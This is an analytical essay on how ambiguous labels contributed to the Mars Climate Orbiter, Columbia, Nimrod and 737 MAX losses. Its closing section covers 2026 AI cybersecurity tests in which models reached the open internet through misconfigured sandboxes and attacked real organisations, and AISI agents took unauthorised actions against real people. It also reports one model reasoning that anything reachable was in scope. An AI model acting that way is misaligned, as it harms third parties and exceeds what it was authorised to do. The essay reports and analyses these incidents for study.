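One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons. If a thruster pushed with one pound-force for one second, the ground software recorded an impulse of 1, but the correct figure in newton-seconds, the required unit, was 4.45. The navigators therefore allowed for only 22% of each push. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a training document about the accident, says that the ground software increased the figures by a factor of 4.45, but the board found that the file understated the thrusters' effect.

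The error from a single firing would have been tiny. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so an impulse of one pound-force second would have changed its speed by about 7.1 millimetres per second. Anyone who read the number as newton-seconds would have calculated 1.6. Uncorrected, the difference of 5.5 millimetres per second adds up to just under half a kilometre a day. But the flight lasted nine months, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected.

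The navigators had expected fewer firings because they thought the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter had a panel on only one side, so sunlight exerted much more torque on it. Engineers had originally planned to flip the orbiter daily to cancel this effect, but later dropped the plan without telling the navigators. This mistake fits Hanks's account better than the unit error does, because the navigators filled in details about the orbiter from a spacecraft they already knew.

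The extra firings may have turned a survivable error into a fatal one. The orbiter ended up 169 kilometres lower than planned. If the error was proportional to the number of firings, the expected number would have put the orbiter only 12 to 17 kilometres too low. This estimate is crude, since it ignores the timing of the firings and the navigators' corrections, but an error of that size would have left a wide margin of safety.

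On 15 September 1999 the orbiter made its last planned course correction. Eight days later, it was due to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on its first approach. After the correction, the navigators' estimates of that altitude began to fall.

| Closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Target of the last planned correction | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Lowest estimate about an hour before arrival | 110 km |
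| Minimum that the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
| Reconstruction afterwards, with the units corrected | 57 km |

On 23 September the orbiter fired its main engine and passed behind Mars, as planned, but its signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted. Controllers never regained contact. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went back into orbit around the Sun.

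### Warnings that stayed informal

The navigators had known for months that something was wrong. For the first four months of the flight they could not use the file because it had format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied on emails from Lockheed Martin to learn when the thrusters had fired, and estimated the effects themselves. The corrected file became available in April 1999, and within a week they could see that it understated the thrusters' effect on the orbiter's path.

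The navigators could not easily see how large the error was. They measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift, the change in its radio frequency caused by motion towards or away from the Earth. The thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the orbiter and the Earth, so most of the error did not show up in the measurements. The push was also at right angles to the direction of flight, so it changed how close the orbiter would come to Mars.

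As the orbiter neared the planet, the navigators calculated its path from Doppler data alone, from distance measurements alone, and from both together. The calculations from Doppler data alone consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

JPL had a formal procedure for reporting such problems, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, but the navigators discussed their concerns informally and by email. Some people on the project did not know what the formal reports were for. NASA's investigation board found that the navigators had failed to get their concerns across to the spacecraft team or management, and that the spacecraft team did not understand those concerns. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, had not taken part in design reviews or ground software testing, and were working on three missions at once. Only one navigator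 and the team leader handled the orbiter.

The last chance to raise the orbiter's path was a fifth course correction, included in the plan for emergencies. Mission staff discussed it shortly before arrival, but nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for it, and a change of plan could have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for the Polar Lander. The latest altitude estimate, 110 kilometres, was still above the survivable minimum, and they kept to the original timetable.

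On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later the cause was known. This is strong evidence that a proper conversation in April would also have found it, although everyone was no doubt paying closer attention after the loss.

### Was it terminology drift?

The orbiter's file fails the substitution test. When the bare number 1 is replaced with "one pound-force second" on one side and "one newton-second" on the other, the navigators' calculation no longer follows from the data. The two teams attached different units to the same number, and the mistake was invisible as long as nobody stated the unit.

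The case is awkward because the teams already had an agreed definition. The interface specification gave the unit, but in the board's words it "was not followed". The navigators read the file as specified. Lockheed Martin did not consistently work in pounds either, since the software on board the orbiter did the same calculation correctly in metric units. So this was not a disagreement between two companies over whether impulse was in pounds or newtons.

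The board said that the ground software's programmers needed more training in using the specification and in why it mattered. In its second report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000), it called the team's inexperience a key factor in the unit error. Neither finding establishes whether the programmers forgot the required unit or never looked it up. An article in the magazine of IREB, the International Requirements Engineering Board, distinguishes misconceptions about a task from local errors in numbers or units, which it attributes to inattention or distraction. The orbiter's error may have been such a slip, or it may have come from habit. American propulsion engineers have often worked in pounds, and a programmer used to them might not have thought to check the unit.

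The loss of the orbiter is at most a borderline example of terminology drift. A file whose numbers have the wrong unit is as misleading as a word with two meanings, but the specification was unambiguous and the programmers did not apply it. A clearer definition would not have prevented the loss, and even a perfect tool for finding ambiguity in requirements would have passed the specification.

NASA's managers saw the failure to catch the unit error as a bigger problem than the error itself. Edward Weiler, then in charge of space science at the agency, said in NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999) that people sometimes make errors, and blamed NASA's systems engineering and checks for not detecting this one. The board's second report likewise put systems engineering first among five problem areas, alongside project management, communication, mission assurance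 and the lack of involvement by JPL's technical divisions. During the flight, the project had no mission systems engineer to connect the spacecraft team with the teams on the ground.

The board's first report seems to take a different view, because it names the failure to use metric units as the accident's single "root cause". NASA's procedures defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that the organisation could have controlled, so the term identifies where the chain began and doesn't imply that the unit error mattered most. A reader who takes "root cause" in its everyday sense, as the deepest explanation, will misread the finding. Ten years later, NASA's training document called the same error the "proximate cause", which in ordinary English is close to the opposite of a root cause, and listed the failures of checking and communication as "underlying issues".

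Vague language also played some part in the wider problems. NASA was running its Mars missions under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper". Leveson notes that the reports on the Polar Lander found the slogan too poorly defined to ensure that it meant more than budget cuts. The agency had also replaced "oversight" of its contractors with "insight", which in practice meant that far fewer people monitored them. Better definitions probably would not have helped much, because the Mars programme had agreed to do more work with less money and fewer people.

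### What the specification could not show

The specification had an unintended effect on the outcome. According to the board, the people modelling the orbiter's path assumed that the data were in metric units because the requirements specified metric units. This was reasonable, but it treated the specification as evidence about the file without establishing that the software did what the specification required. Greenwell's reviewers had objected to a similar step, from "specified" to "valid", in one of their air traffic cases.

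A tester could have checked that premise with little effort by working out the impulse from one thruster firing by hand, in newton-seconds, and following the number through the ground software and the file into the navigators' calculation. An error of a factor of 4.45 would have been a strong clue, since most engineers would recognise the ratio between pounds and newtons. The board found no sign that anyone had run an end-to-end test of the ground software, and could not establish whether independent reviewers had checked it. Nobody had identified the software as critical to the mission, and doing so would have brought it closer scrutiny.

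The orbiter also regularly sent its own figures for the thrusters' effect to Earth, in the correct units, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

Printing a unit beside every number in the file might have helped, but only if the label came from the calculation. If the programmers had copied "newton-seconds" from the specification, the wrong figures would have had a label that looked correct, and the navigators would have had even less reason to doubt them.

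The board recommended an audit of all data passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin for the Polar Lander, to confirm that the data followed the specification. The navigators corrected the lander's software, and the lander reached Mars on the right course. However, the audit concerned data covered by an existing specification, and the requirements did not mention the false signal from the landing legs.

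## Severity and status labels in the Columbia, Nimrod and 737 MAX investigations

No project can study every hazard with equal care, so engineers label hazards and use the labels to decide where to focus their effort. A severity category, such as "major" or "catastrophic", ranks how bad the outcome would be. A status label, such as "open" or "closed", records how much of the work on a hazard is done. For example, nobody had labelled Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software mission-critical, so it did not get the scrutiny that might have caught the unit error.

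Severity and status labels contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each case, engineers had recorded the hazard before it caused the loss.

### How a label decides the work

The clearest examples come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) and *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities.

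| Label | Where | Work it required |
|---|---|---|
| In-Flight Anomaly | Space shuttle | Solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch |
| Action | Space shuttle | Report back by a due date, which could fall after the next launch |
| Minor | Airliners | Keep the chance of failure to 1 in 1,000; no numerical analysis needed |
| Hazardous | Airliners | Keep the chance of failure to 1 in 10 million |

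By convention, the airliner figures are probabilities per flight hour. Reclassifying a failure from "hazardous" to "minor" therefore allows it to happen 10,000 times as often and removes the requirement to calculate how often it will happen.

Engineers have to choose a label before they do most of the analysis that would show whether it is right. A label that is too severe leads to extra work, which will probably reveal the mistake. Engineers skip that work when the label is too mild, so the mistake can remain until something breaks.

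### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

The shuttle's external tank held very cold liquid fuel and oxygen under insulating foam. Pieces of foam came off during launch and hit the Orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds into Columbia's mission STS-107, a large piece struck the left wing and broke through the heat shield on its leading edge. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

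The original design rules allowed almost no debris from the tank, but Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after its first flight in 1981. Over the following two decades, NASA sorted such events with four terms, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board defines roughly as follows:

- An "in-family" problem is one that NASA has "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood".
- An "out-of-family" event is outside the expected range of performance, or new to NASA.
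- An "accepted risk" is a known and understood threat that NASA cannot eliminate, arising from circumstances that it considers unlikely to recur.
- "No safety-of-flight issue" means that the threat is known and understood and does not endanger the crew or vehicle.

The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where the tank joined the Orbiter. The table includes three of the seven known losses from that ramp, along with losses from other parts of the tank.

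| Flight | What happened | How NASA labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, 1983 | First known loss of bipod foam | In-Flight Anomaly, closed once technicians had repaired the tiles |
| STS-50, 1992 | Largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, "not considered a flight or safety issue" in another |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam loss from other parts of the tank | In-Flight Anomalies, closed partly because the debris was "in-family" |
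| STS-87, 1997 | 109 marks more than an inch across | "Out-of-family"; closed ten missions later, when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Bipod foam gouged the insulation on a booster | "Action", with a report due after the next launch |

The meaning of "closed" had already drifted by 1983. The Orbiter's managers closed the STS-7 anomaly because the damage was gone, but the paperwork for the next launch did not mention fixing the cause.

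"In-family" also fails the substitution test. NASA had often seen foam loss, which cameras recorded on 65 of the 79 missions with available pictures, but did not understand it. Engineers blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in the foam. Later tests indicated that two mechanisms NASA had considered a prime source of foam loss could not operate under launch conditions. Calling foam loss in-family was partly an honest mistake, since people who believe a wrong explanation think they understand the problem. The definition was also loose enough for managers to approve repeated out-of-limits performance as in-family.

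Foam loss more clearly failed to meet the definition of "accepted risk", which requires circumstances that are unlikely to recur. Foam came off on most flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the rate of bipod foam losses at about 10%. NASA's headquarters safety office had estimated a 99% probability that the next flight would lose no bipod foam. The office counted from the last loss it knew of before STS-112, so it left out three earlier losses, and it averaged in the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam.

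The difference between those estimates mattered because NASA planned ten launches in less than 16 months. If each flight independently had a 1% chance of losing bipod foam, the chance of losing foam on at least one of the ten flights would be about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). At 10% per flight, it would be about 65%.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, first classified the strike on Columbia as "out-of-family". Under NASA's procedures, the engineers studying it should then have become a "Tiger Team", with set duties and a clear place under the shuttle managers. They became a "Debris Assessment Team" instead. That name had no procedures attached to it, and the managers gave the team no guidance except a deadline.

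On 20 January, a log entry compared the debris with the piece from STS-112, which brought the strike closer to being classified as "in-family". Two days later, a safety manager said he had been told that it was an in-family event, and NASA's most senior safety official left the matter to the shuttle managers. The debris was similar in size and source to the STS-112 piece, but this time it had hit a wing.

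The engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater. They regarded it as "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than they saw in tests. Those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result, partly because the tiles had a tougher lower layer and partly because the tool was "conservative". That label didn't justify discounting the result, because it meant only that Crater overestimated the damage from small pieces, and nobody knew how accurate it was for large ones.

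Engineers tried three routes to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit, so they could find out where the foam had hit. On the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. None of the managers had one, and NASA cancelled its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it.

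"Nobody needs the pictures" follows from "nobody has a requirement" only if any real need would already have reached those managers as an official request. The engineers did need the pictures, but they had asked through informal contacts and their own department.

A contractor's manager then told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but concluded they could not call it mandatory. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they would have had to know that already to prove to managers that they needed the pictures.

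On 24 January the team reported that its analysis, despite large uncertainties, did not show a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later, a manager relayed this to Ham's meeting without the team's charts. He said that "we do not see any kind of safety of flight issue here yet", and Ham summed up with "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". The phrase "no safety-of-flight issue" can mean that engineers have looked and found no danger, which is all the team had done, or that they have shown there is none.

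### Would better definitions have saved Columbia?

The launch schedule is the rival explanation. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. An In-Flight Anomaly after STS-112 would have required NASA to deal with the foam before the next flight. A delay beyond early December would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet. Managers therefore had a strong reason to prefer the word "action".

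They also seem to have understood the danger. On 22 January, Ham asked colleagues whether they could say that foam was too light to cause any "safety of flight" damage. The head of shuttle integration answered "NO", and a tile specialist explained how a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the vehicle and crew, although he did not expect that this time. NASA had already cancelled the request for pictures by then, and nobody revived it. Ham had also said that little could be done about damage during the flight, and shared definitions would not have corrected that belief.

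Officials did correct the label once, at the review before STS-113, the flight after STS-112. The tank's managers claimed on a slide that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. Senior officials objected and insisted on "accepted risk", which was still wrong by NASA's own definition but more accurate, because it implied that there was a threat. The new label made no difference to the work, and NASA flew STS-113 and STS-107 without changing the tank or updating the hazard report.

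By then, NASA took even the "In-Flight Anomaly" label much less seriously. In 1992 it launched STS-45 before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight, and after STS-87 it flew nine missions with a foam anomaly still open. In December 1988, by contrast, when debris struck Atlantis on STS-27R, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. That was only the second flight after the Challenger disaster, when people were probably more willing to take warnings seriously.

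The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives labels somewhat more weight. It thinks that if managers had classed the foam loss on STS-112 as a more serious threat, they might have reacted differently to the strike on Columbia. The loss was classed only as an "action", so the rules did not require the STS-107 launch review documents to discuss it, and they did not. The Board's view is plausible, but the managers had chosen "action" under schedule pressure, so a clearer definition might only have led them to look for another way around it.

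The word "requirement" is more likely to have affected the outcome. If Ham had asked whether the people analysing the strike needed pictures, they would have said yes, and she could have refused only by overruling them openly, which she might have done. Even with pictures, rescuing the crew would have been difficult, though the investigators thought it might have been possible.

### What "complete" and "independent" meant for Nimrod XV230

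Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the lawyer who led the official review, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems, the contractor, responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

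BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as "independent advisor". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's criticisms of BAE Systems, which had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, had both labels, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards had at least one.

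Neither label was misleading in itself, since "open" meant that work remained and "unclassified" meant that nobody had yet ranked the risk. But according to the review, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the task had been properly completed and that they could sign it off.

A contractor might call such a job complete once it has delivered the documents the customer ordered, while the customer is more likely to take "complete" to mean that someone has assessed every hazard. If BAE Systems used the word in the first sense and the ministry understood it in the second, inferring the second from the first would fail the substitution test, with H73 as the counterexample.

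But the review's findings put Nimrod closer to concealment and carelessness than to terminology drift. The review says that BAE Systems planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners, and it calls part of the company's conduct at the handover deliberate. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes it as describing the production of the safety case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

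If the contract had defined "complete" as "no hazard open or unclassified", the ministry could have checked the claim by counting entries in a list, without knowing anything about fuel pipes. But people who were ready to sign without looking at the hazards might not have asked for the list or checked it.

The word "independent" gave less assurance than it seemed to. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, but it had not necessarily formed its own view of the hazards. If the ministry took QinetiQ's presence at the handover as a second check, that check relied at least partly on BAE Systems' own account of the work.

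### One name for a changing function on the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a wrong reading could activate it when it wasn't needed.

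Boeing had used the name MCAS for several different things:

| Version of MCAS | Where it worked | Boeing's safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| On a military tanker based on the 767 | High speed | Not part of the 737 MAX's certification |
| On the 737 MAX, up to revision C of its requirements | High speed | Included in the system safety assessment |
| On the 737 MAX, from revision D | High and low speed | Assessment not updated |

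Boeing added the low-speed function during flight tests because the aircraft did not handle acceptably as it approached a stall. The US regulator certified the aircraft with revision E. In a covering letter, the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and asked whether poor communication had led people to overlook its consequences.

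Anyone who took the statement "Boeing has assessed the safety of MCAS" to cover the certified aircraft was assuming that a system shown to be safe at high speed is also safe at low speed. The case resembles the GM ignition switch that changed while its part number stayed the same, except that Boeing had considered the assumption. Its engineers judged that high speed was the critical case, so the assessment needed no revision. Inside the company, this looks like a mistaken engineering judgement, which a new name would not necessarily have prevented.

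The unchanged name mattered more at the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing did not update the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the low-speed function, and it described MCAS in pieces across several documents. Its engineers also did not consider MCAS "new or novel", partly because the tanker already used it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences from the tanker's version were important enough that Boeing should have told the FAA that MCAS was novel.

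The certification rules had a similar weakness. When a company modifies an existing aircraft, it has to reassess the parts it changes and "areas affected by the change". That phrase did not cover the angle sensor, because MCAS did not affect it, even though a false reading from the sensor could activate MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to add "areas affecting a change", and also complained that the rules did not clearly define "affect", "substantial" or "material".

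The panel believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis if its technical staff had known the details of MCAS, and that the agency's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is the strongest official support in any of the three cases for the view that an accurate description would have changed the outcome. But it supports fuller information more than better definitions, because a precise definition of MCAS would have helped only if it had reached the right people at the FAA.

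Pressure and a shortage of staff may have made that less likely. The FAA delegated much of the certification to about 1,500 people within Boeing and had an office of 45 to oversee them. Investigators found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator. Those engineers also had to try to resolve problems within the company before involving the FAA's experts. Boeing had some reason to play down differences between the MAX and the previous 737, because it had argued that their similarity justified exemptions from newer rules.

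After the crashes, Boeing produced an integrated safety assessment covering MCAS. An expert panel accepted the final version, dated August 2020, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### A "major" hazard and a four-second pilot

Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard, according to the Lion Air accident report cited in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). The writer, an aviation blogger, asks why it was not rated "hazardous", since MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing had considered repeated activations but concluded they were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

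The severity category therefore depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. If the pilot took eight seconds, it would move about 2.2 degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance on test flights. A test pilot who triggers a fault on purpose has to wait before correcting it, typically one second for recognising the problem and three for reacting. This delay is meant to stop test pilots, who know what is coming, from making the aircraft look easier to handle than it is. Aircraft makers seem to have treated the delay as a prediction that an ordinary pilot would respond within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures and cited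 a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

This clearly fails the substitution test. "Test pilots should wait four seconds before they respond" does not imply "airline pilots will respond within four seconds". Both can be called "pilot response time", and the number is the same, so it is easy to substitute one for the other without noticing.

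In the accidents, the crews also faced other alarms caused by the faulty sensor. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. It added that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

Boeing reused another number in a similar way. For an MCAS failure that it did rate "hazardous", it had to show a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions at the time, so a system failure rate of one in 10,000 was low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for helping to choose flight tests, not for this calculation.

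The phrase "worst case" also discouraged analysis. Boeing had studied the combination of a missing angle-of-attack reading on one side and a false reading on the other, and had rated it catastrophic. It did not update that study when it added MCAS, because no rating is worse than catastrophic. The study therefore did not cover what a single false reading could now do, a failure that seemed less severe but needed only one sensor to go wrong.

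The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard whose main protection is crew action, in case it could be catastrophic. A simpler precaution would be to state the assumption in the label, as in "major if the crew responds within four seconds", so that reviewers know to question it.

### Words and incentives

In most of these cases, the chosen label or reading led to less work or an easier test. This is only weak evidence that incentives, such as a tight schedule, explain the choices. Simple confusion should produce overcautious labels as well as lenient ones, but overcautious labels waste time and money without causing crashes, so a set of accidents will contain mostly lenient labels whatever the reason for them.

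A vague label lets people under pressure choose the convenient meaning without saying anything they know to be false. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the investigators' list of organisational causes of the Columbia accident, which includes schedule pressure and the "mischaracterization of the shuttle as operational rather than developmental". People expect an operational vehicle to keep to a schedule, so the label probably made the schedule seem more reasonable.

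A better way to separate the effect of the label from that of the pressure is to look for cases where only one changed. When officials improved the label for foam before STS-113, the pressure and the foam both remained. This suggests that the label was not the reason the shuttle kept flying.

A rush to finish one aircraft, however, cannot fully explain the four-second assumption, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes it as a habit among aircraft makers and gives the 737 MAX as an example. A general wish to avoid expensive design changes may have helped it survive. But the FAA, which was not selling aircraft, had accepted the practice for years, and the number came from its own guidance. Stating whose response the four seconds described, and in what conditions, would have given engineers at Boeing and the FAA a reason to ask for evidence about ordinary pilots.

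## "Isolated" and "no internet access" in outside tests of AI models

AI developers often pay outside companies to test a model before its release. One common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards for such tests to see what it could do without them. This is safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers. The people who approve a test often rely on a short description of the set-up, such as "isolated" or "no internet access". Like "pilot response time" on the 737 MAX, these phrases look too plain to need a definition.

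In 2026 it emerged that some tests built by Irregular, an Israeli start-up, had been wrongly described as "isolated" or having "no internet access". Models from four of its customers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had got online and broken into real organisations' systems.

### Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's network

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of one of its test environments and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation,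 so Anthropic counted three incidents.

Each time, Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But that statement was about machines in Irregular's test environment, which were online.

The incident with the most serious impact began when Irregular's engineers made up a name for the target company without realising that it matched a real web domain, as Irregular explained in its August post *Addressing Recent Incidents*. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one and attacked that instead.

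One name therefore referred to two companies, as in Stoneham's example of the two men called John Doe. The argument "The target is called X, and this website belongs to X, so this website is the target" works only if there is just one X. Irregular says the instructions also gave the target's internal network addresses. Identifying the target by those addresses instead of by name would show that the real website was somewhere else.

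On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of real connections, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as severe. The wider search was also better designed because it looked for traces of the internet rather than relying on anyone's belief about which tests were online.

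In the same post, Anthropic took back part of its July account, which had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it judged their behaviour misaligned.

Models attacked something real in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations, and says the trouble usually started hundreds of steps into a run. The internet connection may have been open in many more runs in which no model misused it. Reading transcripts was therefore a slow way to find the fault, whereas trying to open a public website from a test machine could have revealed it before any model started work.

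### A "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration"

Anthropic's July post gives two explanations for why the machines were online. One is "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and the other is a misconfiguration that neither company knew about until Anthropic's review.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is hard to reconcile with neither company knowing about the internet connection. If Irregular had deliberately left the internet on while Anthropic thought it was off, they would have misunderstood each other, but Irregular would have known about the connection. If neither company knew, they agreed about the set-up and were both wrong. They may still have misunderstood each other about something else, such as who was supposed to check.

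Most later accounts give the technical explanation. OpenAI (2026), disclosing a similar break-in on 4 August, described Irregular's tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet" and blamed a misconfiguration alone. Meta said Irregular had incorrectly allowed Meta's model to go online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". By September, Anthropic was also calling the cause a misconfiguration. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

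The word "misunderstanding" nevertheless spread. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the word to OpenAI, although it does not appear in OpenAI's post.

Irregular's post also leaves open the possibility of a misunderstanding. The company wrote that "controlled internet access" is sometimes critical to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. It also promised a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each exercise's set-up, assumptions and parameters, "to prevent future misunderstandings". An evaluator that runs some exercises online and others offline needs a reliable way to tell customers which exercises have internet access.

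### Several senses of "isolated"

Even a correctly configured test can be isolated from the tester's own systems but still connected to everyone else's, so calling it "isolated" is ambiguous. Anthropic pointed out that its evaluations ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That separation protected Anthropic but not the companies that Claude attacked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, likewise isolated its test agents from the rest of its own infrastructure while giving them open internet access.

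ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes two other test environments that were only partly cut off from the internet. The environment from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but it was connected to a server for software packages, and the models got out through a flaw in that server. In a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the testing firm Frontier Security had blocked most of the web, but its list of permitted sites, meant for software maintenance, included GitHub, where the model found the answers. A tester could truthfully have described the first environment as having "no direct internet access" and the second as having "no unrestricted internet access", and a hurried reader could have taken either to mean "no internet access".

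A list of permitted connections would be harder to misread than any of these phrases. Even a tightly restricted test usually needs a connection to the model, which often runs on its developer's computers.

"No internet access" can also be a description or a rule. A sign saying "No lifts in this building" describes the building, so a visitor who finds a lift will assume the sign is out of date and use the lift. "No smoking in this building" is a rule, and it still applies if the visitor finds an ashtray. Anthropic's prompt was a description. Once it was false, it didn't forbid anything, and it gave the model a reason to mistake real websites for simulated ones.

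### What was "in scope"

In security testing, the scope is the set of systems that the tester has permission to attack. Anthropic and Irregular describe the instructions differently. Irregular stresses that the instructions included the target's name and internal addresses, and did not tell the models to attack the real domain. Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

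Both can be right, because telling someone where a target is does not rule out other places. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the incident with the matching names, recognised that it had reached a real company. According to its written reasoning, the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. This assumes that a tester may attack anything it can reach, which is nearly true in a sealed exercise, where everything reachable was put there for the exercise, but false on the open internet.

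AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved, some of them aimed at real people. AISI found no resulting harm.

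| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt told the model about the internet | That there was none | Nothing about how to use it |
| What the prompt told the model about scope | Nothing, though at least one named a target | Which networks were in and out of scope |
| Runs with unauthorised activity | 7 | 10 |

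AISI's rate of about 8% is not comparable with Anthropic's far lower rate, because every AISI agent had internet access, while nobody has published how many of Irregular's runs had an open connection. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's tests and took part in 43 of the 122 runs.

AISI assumed, without saying so, that an agent given internet access to download tools would use it only for that. The term "internet access" covers both reading a page and writing to a stranger. The institute explains that it had previously been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed to be told the difference. A human contractor would probably have understood without being told that permission to use the office internet does not include permission to deceive people on it.

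The wording was not the only cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go outside its scope to solve the exercise. In others, the agent went outside its scope even though it had everything it needed.

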